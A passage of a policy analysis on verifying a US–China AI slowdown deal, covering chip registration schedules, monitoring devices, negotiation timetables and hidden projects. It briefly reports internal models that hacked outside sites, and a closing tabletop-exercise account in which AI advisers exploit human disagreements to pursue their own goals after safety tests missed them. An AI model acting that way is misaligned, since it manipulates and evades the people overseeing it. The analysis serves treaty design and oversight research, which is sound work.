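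Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, but that the vast majority of the methods it reviewed needed years of development.

MIRI's draft includes a schedule for finding clusters, or groups of linked chips. It measures their size in H100-equivalents, so one newer chip can count as several H100s.

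| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time it needs for a banned training run | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each registration deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run started on the first day. The deadlines can come too late if a cheater links several small clusters over the internet. Ten clusters of 100 chips could in principle finish in 12 days, but none would have to register until day 100. The schedule also assumes that governments have been tracking domestic chips since before the treaty begins. The treaty text is stricter, giving governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

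Counting chips does not show how they are being used, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an existing one (inference). Inspectors with access to a whole lab could read its logs, but a government that wanted to cheat could falsify them, and detecting that is harder.

| When it could be ready | Method | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Satellites, power records, sales records, interviews, inspectors | Where large sites are and how many chips they hold |
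| Weeks to months (a guess) | Slow connections between groups of chips | That a site cannot take part in a large training run |
| 1–2 years | Monitoring devices added to existing chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared |
| 2–5 years | Tamper-resistant features built into chips | Location and use, without inspectors on site |

Limiting the connections between chips looks especially useful for a fast deal. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that a shared training run needs. An inspector can check the cables without reading any code.

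The longer estimates have barely shrunk. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one add-on device in less than two years. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten put Plan A's monitoring technology one to two years away. The devices may differ, but after two years governments evidently still don't have one they can use. Before September's plan appeared, fewer than 100 people worldwide were working full time on checking frontier AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to lead a consortium with industry that would build and deploy prototypes.

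The interim plan has the opposite priorities. It argues that plenty of money and experts will become available once leaders are frightened, so today's specialists should work on tools that governments could use and trust in the first month. That is sensible for inspection procedures and chip records. It is riskier for devices, because hardware has to be designed, tested and installed in sequence, and more money can only shorten that process so much.

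### Two timetables

The table gives an optimistic and a pessimistic timetable, both based mostly on historical cases. Day 0 is the day leaders accept that they need a deal.

| Milestone | Optimistic day | Source of the figure | Pessimistic day | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 6 | Precedent: Kennedy's secret deliberations, 1962 | 128 | Precedent: the wait for US–China AI talks, May to September 2026 |
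| Agreed terms | 16 | Precedent: 10 days for the final test ban talks, 1963 | 318 | Precedent: 190 days to agree on the Washington–Moscow hotline |
| Limits in effect | 17 | Precedent: 1 day for the first American withdrawal step, 1991 | 395 | Precedent: 77 days to bring the test ban into force |
| Declared sites checked | 54 | Precedent: in Syria, 17 days for inspectors to arrive and 21 to visit most sites | 515 | Guess: MIRI's 120 days for registering chips |
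| Devices monitor what chips do | 381 | Guess: 1 year after agreed terms | 1,048 | Guess: 2 years after agreed terms |

If the window is three months (91 days), inspectors finish checking the declared sites with 37 days to spare on the optimistic timetable. On the pessimistic one, the two sides first meet more than a month after the window closes. If the window is 18 months (about 548 days), every step fits on the optimistic timetable, including the devices. On the pessimistic one, the chips are registered with 33 days left, but the devices arrive 500 days too late.

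The three-month case is plausible even if takeoff lasts 18 months. In Gan's model, governments that start at the halfway point of an 18-month takeoff have 2.9 months left.

Most of the optimistic figures come from precedents, but their total is still a guess because it combines the best performances from four different cases, and no single crisis went that well at every stage. The test ban negotiators also had years of earlier talks to build on, and the inspectors in Syria came from a permanent inspectorate. No comparable body exists for AI, so the 38 days between agreeing terms and checking sites are the least reliable part of the timetable.

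Putting limits into effect within a day is more plausible. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after internal models hacked outside sites, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies largely resumed training after strengthening their safeguards. The Trump administration had also used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. These examples show that companies can stop quickly and that the government has some authority over releases, but not whether it could order every company to stop training without a new law.

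The pessimistic timetable could also be too short. It allows 190 days for bargaining, the time Washington and Moscow took to agree on a simple communications link. If agreeing on a slowdown took 597 days, as Iran's lasting nuclear deal did after the interim one, bargaining alone would exceed 18 months.

Not every milestone has to fit into the takeoff window. The start of the limits matters most, on day 17 or day 395 depending on the timetable, because once the limits work, progress slows and the window gets longer. The checks have to fit into the response window, which is about 12 months at the start of a pause in Gan's model. Inspectors check the declared sites 37 days after the limits begin in one timetable and 120 days after in the other, both within that window. In the pessimistic case, the devices arrive almost 22 months after the limits begin, by which time Gan's main example of a pause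 has broken down.

An interim deal would probably need several renewals. If the lasting agreement took 597 days, as it did with Iran, rivals would have to renew a three-month deal six times. Each renewal would let the side that was gaining less ask for better terms.

### Would China accept limits while it is behind?

McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden. In his Council on Foreign Relations article *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he rejects the assumption that both governments want a deal. He argues that China is about eight months behind the United States, thinks it can catch up and will refuse any real limit on its ability to do so. He says that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He proposes tightening those controls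 until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months, which he expects would make China want limits on American AI.

The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap. If China is losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position, so it should welcome one. Both arguments can be right, because they concern different deals. Beijing would probably reject a freeze that kept it eight months behind, but might accept a ceiling that let it catch up. The ceiling would give Washington the harder choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

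Evidence about China's intentions is mixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes trading chips for safety promises but points out that China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, recommends talks with Beijing even though China complied poorly with a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity.

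McGuire also thinks that China has not had a formative scare like the Cuban missile crisis. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before that crisis, then signed the hotline agreement and the test ban within nine months of it. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium is a partial counterexample, although it collapsed. McGuire's remedy is tighter controls, but these need time to widen the gap, and a takeoff of 18 months or less might not leave enough. They could still help by giving the United States more room to slow down alone.

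He adds that any deal would be "impossible to verify", but doesn't explain why. Inspectors could check large, declared data centers with existing methods, so the claim is too strong, though it is a reasonable warning about hidden ones.

### Who decides when it ends?

The policy writer Dean Ball has asked advocates of a pause to say what would end it. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reprints his questions. He asks what standard the two countries would have to meet, who would judge whether they had met it, and what would happen if the two disagreed. He also asks whether Washington would have to stop investors from funding chip factories abroad and researchers from leaving the country, as autocracies do.

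Finke surveyed major arms and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. He recommends a fixed delay, during which a new organization would work out when development could safely resume. Countries could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data center so far took to build. MIRI's draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large AI clusters.

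Finke's solution would speed up agreement because the governments would not have to settle the hardest question first, but it would also postpone the argument that worries Ball. That delay is acceptable in a three-month deal, since either side can decline to renew. In a five-year pause, it would leave companies and investors uncertain, and each government would have reason to appoint people to the new organization who shared its view of when the pause should end.

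Ball's concern about people and money also depends on how long the deal lasts. A few researchers who moved abroad could not build a leading AI company in three months without chips. They might over several years, particularly if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues would therefore bring in nearly every country and restrict chip exports to the rest. Bringing in that many countries would take much longer than a deal between two governments, but the first limits could take effect before then.

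### What inspectors would learn

Whole-lab inspection would give each government a close look at the other's most valuable technology. AI Frontiers argues that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change companies, colleagues share discoveries on internal message boards, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. If one country raced ahead, its rival would soon learn its methods.

This reply understates the difference between leaks and permanent access. A spy gets fragments, sometimes late, while an inspector with access to all the code could learn which ideas worked and which failed. In Gan's model, copying from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress during a pause. If inspections made copying easier, the United States would get better evidence of cheating but have less time to act on it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological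 lead as a drawback of their treaty.

Governments could protect more of their secrets by choosing limits that inspectors can check from a distance. Watching power lines and network cables reveals little about a model's design. MIRI's draft gives inspectors access to training code but forbids them to take data or storage devices away. Checking only the cables protects secrets but misses a small team looking for a better algorithm, and someone may have to read that team's work to stop it. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control.

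### Hidden projects

Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive breakthrough. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying forecast that China could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The median forecast was 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection, 15 times the largest cluster in MIRI's schedule. Newer chips count as several H100s each, so the actual number of chips would be much smaller.

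The estimate of more than a decade depends on starting early. In Plan A, the deal begins a year before AI can do all of a company's coding. One of the plan's creators writes that secret projects become "much more worrying" if the deal begins at that point or later, because they would start with far better AI. A deal made in an acute crisis would very likely begin later, so its negotiators should not count on having ten years to find whatever the other side had hidden.

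Plan A has another weakness, which grows with time because companies can keep adding chips while holding back research. If the deal collapsed, they could redirect all that extra hardware to a race. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder". Plan A leaves open the option of mainly limiting chips instead, which would also be easier to enforce.

AI Frontiers suggests that if inspections fail, either government could, as a last resort, slow the other with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. The threat of these measures might discourage cheating, but it could also turn a dispute over an inspection into the conflict the deal was meant to prevent.

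### Rehearsals

*Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, organized a White House simulation of a US–China AI arms race in 2022. The scenarios included trade wars and real wars, but the details and results remain classified.

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies, safety researchers and AI systems. The person playing the AI draws its goals from a range that includes harmful ones. In one session, a cautious and competent American government proposed a long pause. China accepted, the pause held, and the humans won easily. In another session, which began about nine months before superintelligence, China was the cautious and competent government. The other players acted as the organizers expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

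China failed to get a deal in the second session because it had little to offer. The United States had more computing power and expected to win the race, and even China's economic partners were afraid to support its proposal. One of the organizers thought China could have pushed harder and earlier for a deal. Two games are too few to give reliable odds, particularly when the organizers favor one of the plans, but the games do illustrate how much a fast deal depends on the leading country wanting it.

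In the second game, every important player also came to rely on AI advisers, and the AIs exploited disagreements between humans to pursue their own goals. Safety tests had missed the danger because they checked mainly for blatant misbehavior. Negotiators in a real takeoff would be tempted to use AI to draft terms and analyze inspection data faster. They would have to decide how far to trust it before they had an agreed way to check its work.
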